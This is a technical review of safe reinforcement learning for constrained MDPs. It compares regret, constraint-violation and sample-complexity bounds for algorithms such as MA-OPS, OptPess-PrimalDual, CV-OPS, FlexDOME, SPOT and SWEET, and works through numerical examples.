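| A | 1 | 0.5, or 0.5 + ε | 1 | 0.5 − ρ, or 0.5 + 2ρ |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 − ρ | 1 | 0.5 + 2ρ, or 0.5 − ρ |

The first pair accounts for the term √K/ρ. In the first problem, always playing A is safe and optimal. In the second, A exceeds the budget by ε = 1/(8√K), so a safe learner must play the other actions with a total probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ). This excess is too small to detect reliably in K episodes, so the learner must play the other actions just as often in the first problem, where each use loses 0.5 in reward. For K = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, it plays them about 1,250 times and loses about 620.

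This loss again comes from tightening the budget. No algorithm can estimate a cost much more precisely than 1/√K from K episodes of data, and tightening the budget by that much in every episode loses a total reward of order √K/ρ.

The second pair accounts for 1/(dρ). Both A and B earn much more than the baseline, but the cost of one of them is well above the budget. To be safe in both problems, a policy can play A and B with a total probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). For d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is one episode in six. Each action's cost differs by 3ρ between the two problems, so finding out which one is safe takes on the order of 1/ρ² observations, or about 100 here. Collecting them takes about 600 episodes, most of which earn nothing. In general, the number of episodes is of order 1/(dρ).

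Together, the two pairs show that the regret of MA-OPS has the best possible dependence on K, d and ρ, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem applies to margins of at most 1/8 and to runs of at least 1/(dρ) episodes, and the loss occurs with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. The problems have only one step and three actions, so they do not show whether the dependence on the horizon and the number of states could improve.

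### Can the inverse margin be removed altogether?

Kitamura and colleagues, who developed OPSE-LCMDP, noted that all existing safe algorithms had regret of order √K/d, where d is the safety margin. They left open whether regret of order √K, without the factor of 1/d, was possible.

The first pair shows that it is not. Zuo and Stradi study changing rewards, but the rewards in both pairs stay constant, so the lower bound also holds for ordinary CMDPs. It holds for linear CMDPs too, because they include problems with a finite table of states as a special case. The baseline can have the widest margin of any policy, in which case d = ρ and the regret is at least √K/(32d).

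The costs in the lower bound are random, whereas Kitamura and colleagues' CMDPs assign a fixed cost to each state-action pair, which a learner could discover in a single try. A second step removes this difference by making each action lead to a costly state with a probability equal to the action's mean cost in the table. That state always has a cost of 1, so the costs are now fixed, but the learner still has to estimate the same probabilities.

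An earlier lower bound by Stradi and colleagues implied this answer. It uses two actions with constant rewards and applies even to algorithms that violate the budget, as long as their total positive violation grows more slowly than √K.

This answer describes the worst case. Because ε shrinks as K grows, the hard problem changes with the length of the run, and the regret on any particular problem may grow more slowly. The d in the √K term can also be replaced with ρ, as MA-OPS does in the tabular case, but for linear CMDPs this would require a search that works with features.

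### The baseline's reward matters too

A margin of 0.1 can be a serious handicap or almost harmless, depending on how much the baseline earns. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, show this for bandits, which are problems with a single step per episode. Their algorithm OPB chooses a mixture of actions by being optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, as OptPess-LP does for CMDPs. With A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is of order

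(1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d)·√(AK),

where r₀ is the baseline's expected reward. A baseline with a margin of 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 gives a factor of 3. A baseline with a margin of 0.4 and a reward of 0.2 gives a factor of 5, although its margin is four times as wide. An earlier version of this work, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), scaled the reward bonus with 1/d alone and so could not distinguish a good baseline from a poor one with the same margin.

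The improvement comes from keeping the reward gap in the mixing argument. Pacchiano and colleagues bound this gap by 1 − r₀, but their proof would also work with the gap's true value if the learner knew it. So the relevant ratio is the reward gap divided by the margin.

On the three-state circle, this ratio is 1 for every baseline that Bura and colleagues used, which may explain why DOPE did no worse in simulations with baselines closer to the budget.

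Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that no safe bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of the larger of √(AK) and (1 − r₀)/d². In their hard problems d equals ρ, so the second term has the same dependence on the margin as 1/(dρ). They left open whether this squared dependence is the best possible. For long runs, the newer bound, of order √K/ρ, is stronger. With K = 1,000,000 and d = ρ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the number of actions and the baseline's reward, their bound gives 1,000 and the newer one 10,000.

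Their simulations give some evidence that narrow margins make learning harder in practice. In one experiment, the safe action was to do nothing, which incurred no cost, so the margin equaled the budget. Learning became harder as they lowered the budget from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. However, the budget of 0.8 did not restrict the best action, so part of the difference between the settings is unrelated to the margin.

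### When a better baseline is worth more than more data

For algorithms that keep their original baseline, the average regret per episode is roughly proportional to the ratio of reward gap to margin, divided by √K. Halving the ratio therefore reduces average regret about as much as running four times as many episodes. A baseline with a lower ratio is preferable, even if its margin is narrower.

For example, the baseline that runs the device fast in four steps out of ten and throws the output away has a reward gap of 5 and a margin of 1, so its ratio is 5. Always running slow has the same gap but a margin of 5, so its ratio is 1. If the learner knew these gaps, switching from the first baseline to the second would reduce the factor in the OPB bound from 11 to 3. Getting the same reduction in the bound from more data alone would take about 13 times as many episodes. The baseline that uses fast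 mode 49 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, so replacing it with the always-slow policy would widen the margin fifty-fold but leave the ratio at 1. If rewards may change between episodes, though, a baseline that earns a high reward in one episode may earn nothing in the next, so the margin is a safer guide for choosing a baseline.

With MA-OPS, how much a better baseline helps depends on the length of the run. Again leaving out the size of the problem, the search accounts for most of the regret when d√K is below 1. When d√K is far below 1, doubling the baseline's margin d nearly halves the total regret. In much longer runs, the margin hardly matters. With K = 1,000,000 and ρ = 1, doubling d from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the regret only from 1,010 to 1,005, whereas it would halve the bound for S-OPS.

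This threshold depends heavily on the size of the problem. Zuo and Stradi bound the length of the search by H²X²A/(dρ) episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where X counts each state separately at each step. The streaming problem has about 200 such states, two actions and 10 steps. If its baseline has a margin of 0.5 and ρ is 5, the formula gives a search of 3.2 million episodes. The search contributes more to the regret bound than the √K term until the run reaches about 32 million episodes. In much shorter runs, an engineer who can supply a baseline with a margin of at least 2.5 from prior knowledge saves the learner the whole search, because that margin is already half of ρ.

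## What can be guaranteed when no safe policy is known?

The algorithms in the last two sections all start from a baseline policy that the user knows to be safe. Without one, no learner can keep every episode within budget, as the example of the device with two unlabelled switches shows. A learner can still limit its violations. Some guarantees limit total violations, some ensure that violations eventually stop, and others cover only the last policy.

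### Learning a price for cost

Most algorithms for this setting are primal-dual. In the standard version, each episode ends with a small update to the policy and another to the Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on cost:

1. The learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(αQ) and rescales. Here α is the step size, and Q is the action's expected future reward minus λ times its expected future cost.
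2. It adds α(C − τ) to λ, where C is the policy's estimated cost and τ the budget, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

Neither update requires a linear program, so the method also suits large problems, including those with neural-network policies.

On the device, the first update raises the share p of fast steps as long as λ is below 1, and the second raises λ as long as p is above one half. Suppose the learner starts with p = 0.5 and λ = 0. Fast steps carry no penalty yet, so p rises and the cost exceeds 5, which makes λ rise too. But p keeps rising until λ reaches its correct value of 1, so the cost is highest at that point. By the time the cost is back at 5, λ is about 2, so p keeps falling until λ has come back down to 1.

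With very small steps, the quantity

(λ − 1)²/2 − 5·ln(4p(1 − p))

never changes, so the swings never die out. From this start, the expected cost moves between 3.46 and 6.54. A smaller step size only makes each cycle longer (about 400 episodes for α = 0.01), as in the simulations by Müller and colleagues.

Over a full cycle, λ returns to its starting value, so the excesses over the budget that raised it must equal the shortfalls that lowered it, and the average cost is exactly the budget of 5. But a user who deploys one of these policies at random has an even chance of getting one that exceeds the budget. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that this random choice also requires storing every policy from the run, and reports the same oscillation on a problem with one step and two actions.

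### What damping costs

Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding two terms, both with weight ν. One rewards randomness in the policy, and the other pulls λ towards zero. On the device, each episode then shrinks the swings to roughly exp(−αν) times their previous size.

Damping also makes the final policy exceed the budget by νλ, because the multiplier now stops changing when C − τ = νλ. With ν = 0.1, the device settles at a cost of about 5.1. A smaller ν reduces this excess but makes the oscillations last longer.

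For a run of K episodes, Müller and colleagues set ν to K^(−1/7), make the step size proportional to K^(−5/7), and cap λ at a value that grows like K^(1/14). The positive violation and the reward shortfall, again without cancellation, then each grow at most like K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. This was the first such bound to grow more slowly than K for an efficient primal-dual method, but it is weak, since halving the bound on average violation per episode takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many episodes.

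The prescribed settings are also very cautious. For a million episodes on the device, they give a step size of 0.0000026, and the full run reduces the proof's measure of error by only about 30 per cent. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical settings need many episodes to show a benefit. In their simulations, they tried six configurations per algorithm and reported the best.

In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trace much of the slowness to the cap on λ. The earlier error bound contains both ν times the cap and 1 divided by the cap. To bring both down to a tolerance ε, the cap has to grow like 1/ε and ν has to shrink like ε². Tran and colleagues prove that a fixed cap is enough, so ν only has to shrink like ε. The number of episodes needed for an accurate last policy falls from order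 ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies that number by 64 instead of 16,384.

Their result also covers problems with linear structure, and in a small simulation of 15,000 policy updates, the damped method oscillated much less than the undamped one. The guarantee still worsens prohibitively fast as the horizon H grows. The better of their two bounds for linear problems contains the factor H¹⁶/ρ⁶, where ρ is the Slater margin. For the device, this factor alone is 6.4 × 10¹¹.

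### OptPess-PrimalDual: a bounded running total

OptPess-PrimalDual, by Liu and colleagues, limits the signed total of constraint violations without preventing the oscillation. The learner doesn't need a known safe policy, but it must be given a cost c⁰, below the budget, that some policy achieves. For the device with unlabelled switches, c⁰ = 0 because the user knows that one switch incurs no cost, though not which one.

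In each episode k, the learner estimates costs at the low end of their confidence intervals and rewards at the high end. It plays the policy that maximises estimated reward minus a price times estimated cost, where the price is λ/((τ − c⁰)H√k). It then adds to λ the policy's estimated cost plus a tightening xₖ, minus the budget:

xₖ = 5H²√(S³A) · (Lₖ + 1)/√(kLₖ), with Lₖ = ln(16S²AHk/δ).

xₖ shrinks like 1/√k, apart from the slowly growing logarithm. Its form is chosen so that the tightenings over K episodes add up to almost exactly 10H²√(S³AKL), where L is the value of Lₖ in the last episode.

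This sum matters because λ keeps a running account. Every estimated excess and every tightening goes into it, so the estimated excesses add up to at most the final λ minus the sum of the tightenings. The true signed violation is therefore at most

(total estimation error) + (final λ) − (sum of tightenings).

The estimation error grows like 8H²√(S³AKL) and λ grows like 4H²√K. Their sum grows more slowly than the sum of the tightenings xₖ, so the signed violation stays below a constant however long the run. Tightening by xₖ reduces the reward by at most xₖH/(τ − c⁰), and these losses add up to regret of order √K.

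The value c⁰ sets how quickly the penalty weight increases with λ. If the user overstates the slack τ − c⁰, the weight increases too slowly, λ can grow larger, and the constraint tightenings may no longer be enough to offset it.

The constant is large. On the device with δ = 0.01, xₖ exceeds the whole budget for the first 510,000 episodes, so no policy fits the tightened budget. It takes about 2.2 million episodes for xₖ to fall to half the slack, and the bound includes a violation of 5 for each of these episodes, for a total of 11 million. Until then, the bound is no better than assuming that the device always runs fast.

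### CV-OPS: finding a baseline first

CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, does not need c⁰ and limits the positive violation. It first searches for a safe policy, ignoring reward, and then runs S-OPS, which mixes that policy, as the baseline, with untested candidates.

The search uses two learning algorithms. One proposes policies with low cost, and the other shifts weight to whichever constraint those policies violate most. With a single constraint, as on the device, there is no weight to shift, so the search only has to learn the policy with the lowest cost.

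The search stops when the total observed slack over all episodes so far exceeds twice the worst-case regret of the two algorithms plus an allowance for noise. The new baseline chooses at random among all the policies played during the search. Some of these policies may exceed the budget, so the baseline is safe only as a mixture. CV-OPS also computes a cautious estimate of the baseline's margin. With high probability, this estimate is at least ρ/2 and no larger than the true margin.

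All the violations fall within the search, because S-OPS is safe once it has a valid baseline. Stradi and colleagues bound the length of the search, and with it the total positive violation, by a constant of order 1/ρ⁴. The formula includes

((10H·ln(1/δ) + H)/ρ)⁴,

which for the device with δ = 0.01 is about 78 million episodes, even without the terms for the two learning algorithms.

The fourth power looks like an artefact of the proof. After t episodes the slack has grown by about ρt, while the stopping threshold grows like √(t·ln t), so the slack reaches the threshold after a number of episodes of order 1/ρ², up to a logarithmic factor. Stradi and colleagues obtain 1/ρ² only for a learning algorithm whose regret bound has no logarithm, but solving the inequality directly gives nearly the same result without that condition. With a square instead of a fourth power, the term above would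 be about 8,900 episodes.

The regret of CV-OPS grows like √K, with a factor that depends on ρ. Stradi and colleagues proved a lower bound that makes some dependence on ρ unavoidable.

### FlexDOME: a margin for every episode

FlexDOME, by Zuo and colleagues, adds a tightening to the damped updates of Müller and colleagues and lets all the settings shrink as training goes on. In episode k they are:

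- step size k^(−5/6);
- damping weight k^(−1/6);
- tightening xₖ = 3.6·√(H³C_B) · k^(−1/6) · (ln(4SAHk/δ))^(1/4), where the constant C_B depends on the size of the problem and on 1/ρ.

The multiplier cannot exceed 4H/ρ, so FlexDOME doesn't need a safe policy but does need ρ or a lower bound on it, as does the algorithm of Müller and colleagues.

The proof bounds the excess over the budget separately for each episode. The excess is at most the learning error, plus the damping weight times 4H/ρ, minus xₖ, and it is zero if this bound is negative. The second term accounts for the upward shift caused by damping. The learning error has three parts. The effect of the starting point shrinks like k^(−1/2), the error from finite steps like k^(−1/3), and the estimation error like k^(−1/6).

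A tightening that also shrinks like k^(−1/6), with a large enough constant in front, eventually exceeds the sum of the errors. From then on no episode violates the budget, so the total positive violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors. OptPess-PrimalDual needs its tightenings to cover the errors only in total over all episodes, so its guarantee still allows episodes over budget to alternate with episodes under it.

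The tightening that provides this protection lowers the reward by up to xₖH/ρ in each episode, and these losses add up to order K^(5/6). The average shortfall per episode shrinks like K^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound of order √K.

### Too fast or too slow

Suppose the learner's errors on the device can push the cost of episode k above its target by k^(−1/6), which is 1 in the first episode and 0.1 in the millionth. For other schedules, the table gives the largest possible positive violation and the reward lost to tightening over a million episodes. Tightening by x on the device reduces reward by exactly x.

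| Tightening in episode k | In the last episode | Largest positive violation | Reward lost to tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k^(−1/3), too fast | 0.02 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5k^(−1/6), right speed, too small | 0.05 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2k^(−1/6), sufficient | 0.20 | 0 | 240,000 |
| 2k^(−1/12), too slow | 0.63 | 0 | 690,000 |

The fast schedule keeps the first 64 episodes within budget, but it then falls below the error, so almost every later episode can exceed the budget. The slow schedule is as safe as the sufficient one but loses nearly three times as much reward. In the second row, the exponent is right but the constant is too small, so the violation grows like K^(5/6), as fast as the regret.

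Among the safe choices here, k^(−1/6) itself would have the smallest loss, 120,000. A user would have to know the size of the errors to choose it, but the theory gives only a very cautious upper bound on that size.

### The experiments with FlexDOME

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint. Each action either earned a reward or counted towards a safety score, never both, and the safety score had to reach at least half its highest achievable value. They averaged the results over 5 runs of 80,000 episodes. They compared FlexDOME with algorithms including the standard primal-dual method and UOpt-RPGPD, a damped algorithm from 2024 whose violation bound grows like K^(6/7).

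FlexDOME kept the violation near zero, while the other two oscillated and kept accumulating violation. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD. Without the damping terms, the severe oscillations returned.

These runs used a tightening 100,000 times smaller than the theorem requires, and exploration bonuses 1,000 times smaller. The reason is that, for a problem of this size, the formula gives a tightening of at least 4,900 even in the last episode, while an episode's safety score cannot exceed 5. The scaled-down tightening falls from about 0.26 to 0.05.

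The theorem therefore doesn't cover the settings that worked. A larger scaling factor reduced violations but increased regret, so a user has to find the factor by trial and error, which may itself cause violations.

The proven constant isn't useful at this scale either. The proof treats every episode as a full violation until the tightening has fallen to half the Slater margin, which takes on the order of (H³C_B)³ episodes, or about 5 × 10²¹ in this experiment, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

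### Which guarantee covers the last policy?

Zuo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the last policy, with settings that stay fixed during the run. For a tolerance ε, the step size is proportional to ε³, and both the damping weight and the tightening are proportional to ε. After order ε⁻⁴·ln(1/ε) updates, the policy's reward is within order ε of the best and its violation is exactly zero. This proof assumes that the learner already knows the transitions, rewards and costs, whereas Müller and colleagues prove that the last policy converges when the learner has to estimate them.

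With a known model, the method of Müller and colleagues needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ updates and allows a violation of up to ε. The method of Lu and colleagues, which is for discounted problems, allows the same violation but needs only on the order of ε^(−3.5) updates. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this gives 10 billion updates for Müller and colleagues, 23,000 for FlexDOME and 3,200 for Lu and colleagues. FlexDOME achieves zero violation by tightening the constraint, and the other two methods could do the same by aiming slightly below the budget.

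The next table compares the guarantees for learning in an unknown environment.

| Algorithm | Needed in advance | Reward regret | Violation over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | a cost value c⁰ below the budget | √K | constant, signed |
| CV-OPS | only that some policy has slack | √K | constant, positive |
| Müller and colleagues | a lower bound on ρ | K^0.93 | K^0.93, positive |
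| FlexDOME | a lower bound on ρ | K^(5/6) | nearly constant, positive |

On these measures CV-OPS has the best rates and needs the least information. But its regret bound allows good episodes to offset bad ones, unlike the bounds for the last two algorithms. It must also solve a convex optimisation problem in every episode after the search, and the policies it plays can be random mixtures. The damped methods make one update per episode, with little computation, and play a single policy, which is easier to inspect and deploy.

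### When the budget itself is uncertain

The results so far assume that the learner knows the budget exactly. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) drops this assumption. Its examples are a self-driving car on an unfamiliar road and a trial of a new drug, where the safe limit is unknown. Its algorithm, SPOT, observes noisy samples of the limit during each episode and averages them.

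After N observations, the estimate has a confidence width of √(4H²·ln(mSAHK/δ)/N), where m is the number of constraints. A cautious user subtracts this width from the estimated budget, and a user who accepts more risk adds it. SPOT also allows a weighted average of the two resulting budgets. With δ = 0.01 and a million episodes on the device, the width falls to 0.5 after about 34,000 observations.

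Both versions have regret and signed violation of order √K, the same rates as for a known budget. The cautious version does not make individual episodes safe, because SPOT still uses optimistic cost estimates and undamped updates, which can oscillate. Its analysis also assumes that some policy strictly satisfies the cautious budget. This assumption fails at first on the device. If the estimate is exactly 5, the cautious budget is negative until the learner has about 340 observations.

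SPOT can discard old data in case the limit changes, by averaging over only the most recent fraction of episodes. If that fraction is one half and the limit changes after 100,000 episodes, the estimate still includes data from before the change until episode 200,000. The confidence width does not account for such a change, so it is valid only if the average limit stays the same within the window.

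FlexDOME can also estimate a noisy threshold by averaging all past observations. In one experiment, the observed threshold varied from episode to episode with a standard deviation of half its mean. After 1,000 observations, the standard error of the average is 1.6 per cent of the mean, and FlexDOME performed almost as well as a version given the true value. This test kept the mean constant, so it doesn't show how well the method would work if the threshold drifted.

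## How do the accuracy tolerance and a strict constraint set the number of samples?

Regret and total violation measure performance over a whole training run. A user who trains first and deploys later may care more about how many samples an algorithm needs to return a good final policy. This number depends on the tolerance ε, and even more on whether the final policy may exceed the budget at all.

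*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may earn up to ε less than the best safe policy and exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still earn up to ε less but must stay within the budget. Here ε is measured in discounted totals, which range from 0 to 100 for γ = 0.99.

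Under the relaxed goal, a small tolerance can still allow a large constraint violation. A tolerance of 1 is 1 per cent of the largest possible reward, but with the discounted budget of 2.5 from the collision example, it lets the final policy's discounted cost reach 3.5, which is 40 per cent over budget. The reward and cost tolerances do not have to be equal, so a user with a small budget could set a smaller tolerance for the cost.

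### Why the strict goal needs finer estimates

Suppose the learner can estimate the cost of any policy to within an error e. For the relaxed goal, it loosens the budget by e when it solves the estimated problem. The best safe policy still meets the loosened budget, and the policy the learner finds exceeds the true budget by at most 2e. An error of order ε is therefore small enough.

For the strict goal, the learner has to tighten the budget instead. By the mixing argument, tightening by x loses at most x/ρ times the largest reward gap, where ρ is the Slater margin. The gap is at most 1/(1−γ), so the loss stays below ε if

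x ≤ ε(1−γ)ρ.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the tightening can be at most 0.1 for a Slater margin of 10 and at most 0.001 for a margin of 0.1. The learner's cost estimates must be at least this accurate for the tightening to cover their errors.

Estimating totals to within e takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³e²) samples from each state-action pair. With e = ε this gives the relaxed bound, and with e = ε(1−γ)ρ it gives the strict one. For S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the totals are

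- relaxed: SA/((1−γ)³ε²);
- strict: SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²).

Vaswani and colleagues prove these exponents. Their paper gives two sizes for the tightening, ε(1−γ)ρ/20 in the theorem and ε(1−γ)ρ/40 in the proof. Either value works and gives the same exponents.

By the same reasoning, a user who has only a relaxed algorithm can run it with a tolerance of ε(1−γ)ρ/2 and a budget reduced by the same amount. The final policy then meets the strict goal.

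### Can a better algorithm avoid the extra samples?

For the relaxed goal, the bound matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. For the strict goal, Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponents as their algorithm's upper bound, so the extra samples are unavoidable in the worst case.

For example, suppose one policy earns a reward of 100, and another earns nothing but stays below the cost budget by the full Slater margin of 0.1. If the first policy's cost equals the budget, always playing it is optimal. If its cost is 0.001 higher, a safe learner has to play the second policy about 1 per cent of the time, which lowers the reward by about 1. A safe learner that can't tell these cases apart has to accept that loss in both. The full proof uses a reference problem and SA variants, each of which slightly changes the transition probability of a single state-action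 pair. The learner has to sample every pair often enough to rule out its variant.

The table gives the numbers for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The last column is for a problem with 42 state-action pairs, the same number as in media streaming.

| Goal | Samples per pair | Relative to relaxed | Total for 42 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1 million | 1 | 42 million |
| Strict, ρ = 10 | 100 million | 100 | 4.2 billion |
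| Strict, ρ = 0.1 | 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 42 trillion |

The constants and logarithms in the proof multiply even the relaxed goal's sample count by several hundred thousand, so the table is useful for comparing the goals but not for planning how much data to collect.

In the worst case, the strict goal takes 1/((1−γ)ρ)² times as many samples as the relaxed goal. This ratio falls to 1 only if the Slater margin ρ is 100, its largest possible value. A small budget τ rules this out, because ρ cannot exceed τ. With a budget of 2.5, the ratio is at least 1,600.

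The algorithm needs a value for ρ to set how much it tightens the constraint. If the user doesn't know ρ, the learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 using about SA/((1−γ)³ρ²) more samples. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is a ten-thousandth of the total for the strict setting.

Computing time can be a bigger obstacle. After estimating the transition probabilities, the algorithm repeatedly solves an unconstrained problem, updating the penalty on cost each time, and returns a random mixture of the solutions. Rounding the penalties to a fixed grid means the proof has to cover only one policy per grid point, which saves a factor of S over the best earlier bound of this type. But the strict goal requires on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁶ρ⁴ε²) repetitions, which is 10⁸ for ρ = 10 and 10¹⁶ for ρ = 0.1.

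### Where the samples come from

All of these bounds assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, including dangerous ones such as accelerating a car towards a wall. A strict guarantee for the final policy therefore does not cover safety during data collection, and sampling this way on a real system would be neither possible nor safe. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) makes the same assumption for linear CMDPs.

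Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, have the learner collect data in ordinary episodes of H steps instead of from a simulator. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for the strict one, with a tightening of ερ/(2H). For the device with ε = 0.5, the tightening is 0.125. If we keep the factors of 2 in the settings but leave out other constants and logarithms, the relaxed goal takes 32,000 episodes and the strict goal 128,000.

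Removing the simulator does not make exploration safe, because the learner deliberately underestimates the costs of unfamiliar actions so that it will try them. The learner's signed violation after K episodes is at most about √(SAH³K) − Kx, where x is the tightening. In the strict run on the device, this bound rises to 4,000 after 32,000 episodes and returns to zero only at the end. The final policy is a random mixture of all the policies the learner played, so it satisfies the budget on average even if many of those policies do not.

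### Long-run averages

A system that runs indefinitely has no horizon to put into these formulas, so Wei and colleagues use the bias span W and the expected settling time B, which they call the transient time. These two quantities also determine their discount factor.

For example, suppose a machine costs nothing per step while working and 1 per step while faulty, and switches between the two states with probability 0.05 at each step. Over any long run, starting faulty instead of working adds about 10 to the expected total cost, so the bias span for cost is 10.

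The transient time matters because a system can settle in different places. A robot might wander for 50 steps on average before it enters one of two rooms that it can never leave, and its long-run cost depends on which room it enters. If the estimated transition probabilities are off by α at each step, the estimated chance of entering the higher-cost room can be off by up to 50α. That error remains in the estimated long-run average cost however long the robot runs.

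The algorithm needs on the order of SA(B + W)/ε² samples for the relaxed goal and SA(B + W)/(ε²ρ²) for the strict goal, where ε and ρ are amounts per step. For the strict goal, it tightens the budget by ερ/32. With B + W = 20, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the relaxed goal requires 2,000 samples per state-action pair and the strict goal requires 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These upper bounds assume a limit on how much random variation can build up over a run. Without this assumption, converting the relaxed discounted bound to long-run averages would give an extra factor of 1/ε. The user also has to supply bounds on B and W, and on ρ for the strict goal.

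For the strict goal, a lower bound of order SAW/(ε²ρ²) holds for every learner, including those that use earlier samples to decide where to sample next. A second lower bound, of order SAB/(ε²ρ²), holds only for learners that sample every state-action pair equally often. A learner that concentrates on the states where the robot wanders might therefore need fewer samples than the upper bound.

In all three settings, the strict goal multiplies the number of samples by the inverse square of the Slater margin per step.

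| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Margin per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with simulator | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | (1−γ)ρ |
| Episodes, no simulator | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | ρ/H |
| Long-run average, with simulator | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ρ²) | ρ |

### Exploring safely before the reward is known

If the learner must also stay within budget while it collects data, it again needs a baseline policy. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies a learner that explores before anyone has specified the reward. The user then supplies a reward, and possibly a new cost and budget, and the learner must use the data it already has to compute a policy that meets the strict goal. Every policy the learner plays while exploring must have an expected cost within the original budget.

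The SWEET algorithm computes an uncertainty U for each policy, which bounds the error in any estimated total under that policy. It then explores in two phases.

1. It plays only the baseline until the baseline's estimated cost plus its uncertainty is at least half the baseline margin below the budget.
2. It considers all policies whose estimated cost plus uncertainty fits the budget, and plays the one with the largest uncertainty. It stops when that uncertainty falls below a threshold.

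Huang and colleagues scale costs and rewards so that the total for an episode is at most 1. On this scale, the streaming problem's budget and Slater margin are both 0.5. A baseline that uses a fifth of the budget has a margin of d = 0.4, and a tolerance of 0.5 before scaling becomes ε = 0.05.

The first phase takes on the order of HS²A/d² episodes, or about 55,000 in this example. Its length does not depend on ε, and the learner does not violate the constraint during this phase because it only plays the baseline. Kitamura and colleagues found the same 1/d² dependence for their baseline episodes.

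If ε is small, the second phase ends at a threshold of ερρ′/10, where ρ is the Slater margin under the original budget and ρ′ is the smallest Slater margin under any constraint the user might supply later. In the example, the threshold is 0.00125, which is one fortieth of the tolerance.

The threshold contains the margin ρ′ as a factor because the final computation uses the uncertainty to tighten the constraint, so the uncertainty has to be of order ερ′. It also contains the margin ρ because policies that were unsafe to explore may be preferred under a new constraint. SWEET never plays such a policy alone, but it can consider mixtures of it with a safe policy. If the unsafe policy makes up a tenth of a safe mixture, the mixture has at least a tenth of that policy's uncertainty. Once every safe mixture is below the threshold, the unsafe policy's uncertainty is at most ten times the threshold.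 A larger ρ allows the unsafe policy a larger share and therefore a higher threshold.

The second phase takes on the order of HS²A/(ρ²ρ′²ε²) episodes. For the streaming problem this is about 56 million, compared with 3.5 million without constraints. If both margins, ρ and ρ′, were a tenth of the largest possible total instead of half, the constraints would multiply the number of episodes by 10,000. The claim in the paper's title therefore correctly describes how the amount of data grows with S, A, H and ε, but it holds only if the margins are treated as constants.

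The baseline margin d matters more in low-rank problems, where a few features determine the transition probabilities but the learner must discover them. In these problems, SWEET takes random actions at two steps of each episode, each with probability d/6, which uses up a third of the margin. The learner therefore acts at random at about one in 15 of these steps when d = 0.4, and one in 60 when d = 0.1. Because random actions are so rare, the main phase is longer by a factor of 1/d², so a narrow margin slows the learner down even after it has stopped relying on the baseline.

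### Several objectives

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) covers learners with several rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency, and weights for the user's preferences among them. For each reward, a policy has a weighted shortfall from the best value that a safe policy can achieve. The policy's score is roughly the largest of these shortfalls. With a single reward, the gap between a policy's score and the best score is the ordinary reward shortfall.

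Their algorithm CSTRL keeps every policy it plays within budget by mixing each candidate with the baseline, as S-OPS does. In each round it runs one episode for the combined score and one for each separate reward, so three rewards require four episodes. To bring the gap below ε, it needs on the order of

H¹⁰S³A/(d⁴ε²)

rounds. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many rounds, while halving the baseline margin takes 16 times as many. The fourth power may be avoidable. It comes from a bound on the use of the baseline that grows like 1/d², as in the original analysis of S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi later reduced that bound to 1/d, and if their argument also works for CSTRL, the number of rounds would grow only like 1/d².

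The length of the first phase and the violation it permits depend on how much the learner knows in advance. The table gives results for the device with a baseline margin of 4, a Slater margin of 5, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, where n is the number of constraints and T the number of rounds. The last row omits constants and logarithms, so its length cannot be compared with the one above it.

| Known in advance | Length of first phase | On the device | Total violation permitted |
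|---|---|---|---|
| a safe policy and its cost | none | 0 | 0 |
| a safe policy only | at most 1 + 8H²·ln(4nT/δ)/d² | 991 | 0 |
| only that some policy has slack | order (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ρ² | 804 | H per round, or 8,040 |

In the second case, the learner measures the safe policy's cost as OptPess-LP does, but uses a confidence width that correctly grows with the horizon.

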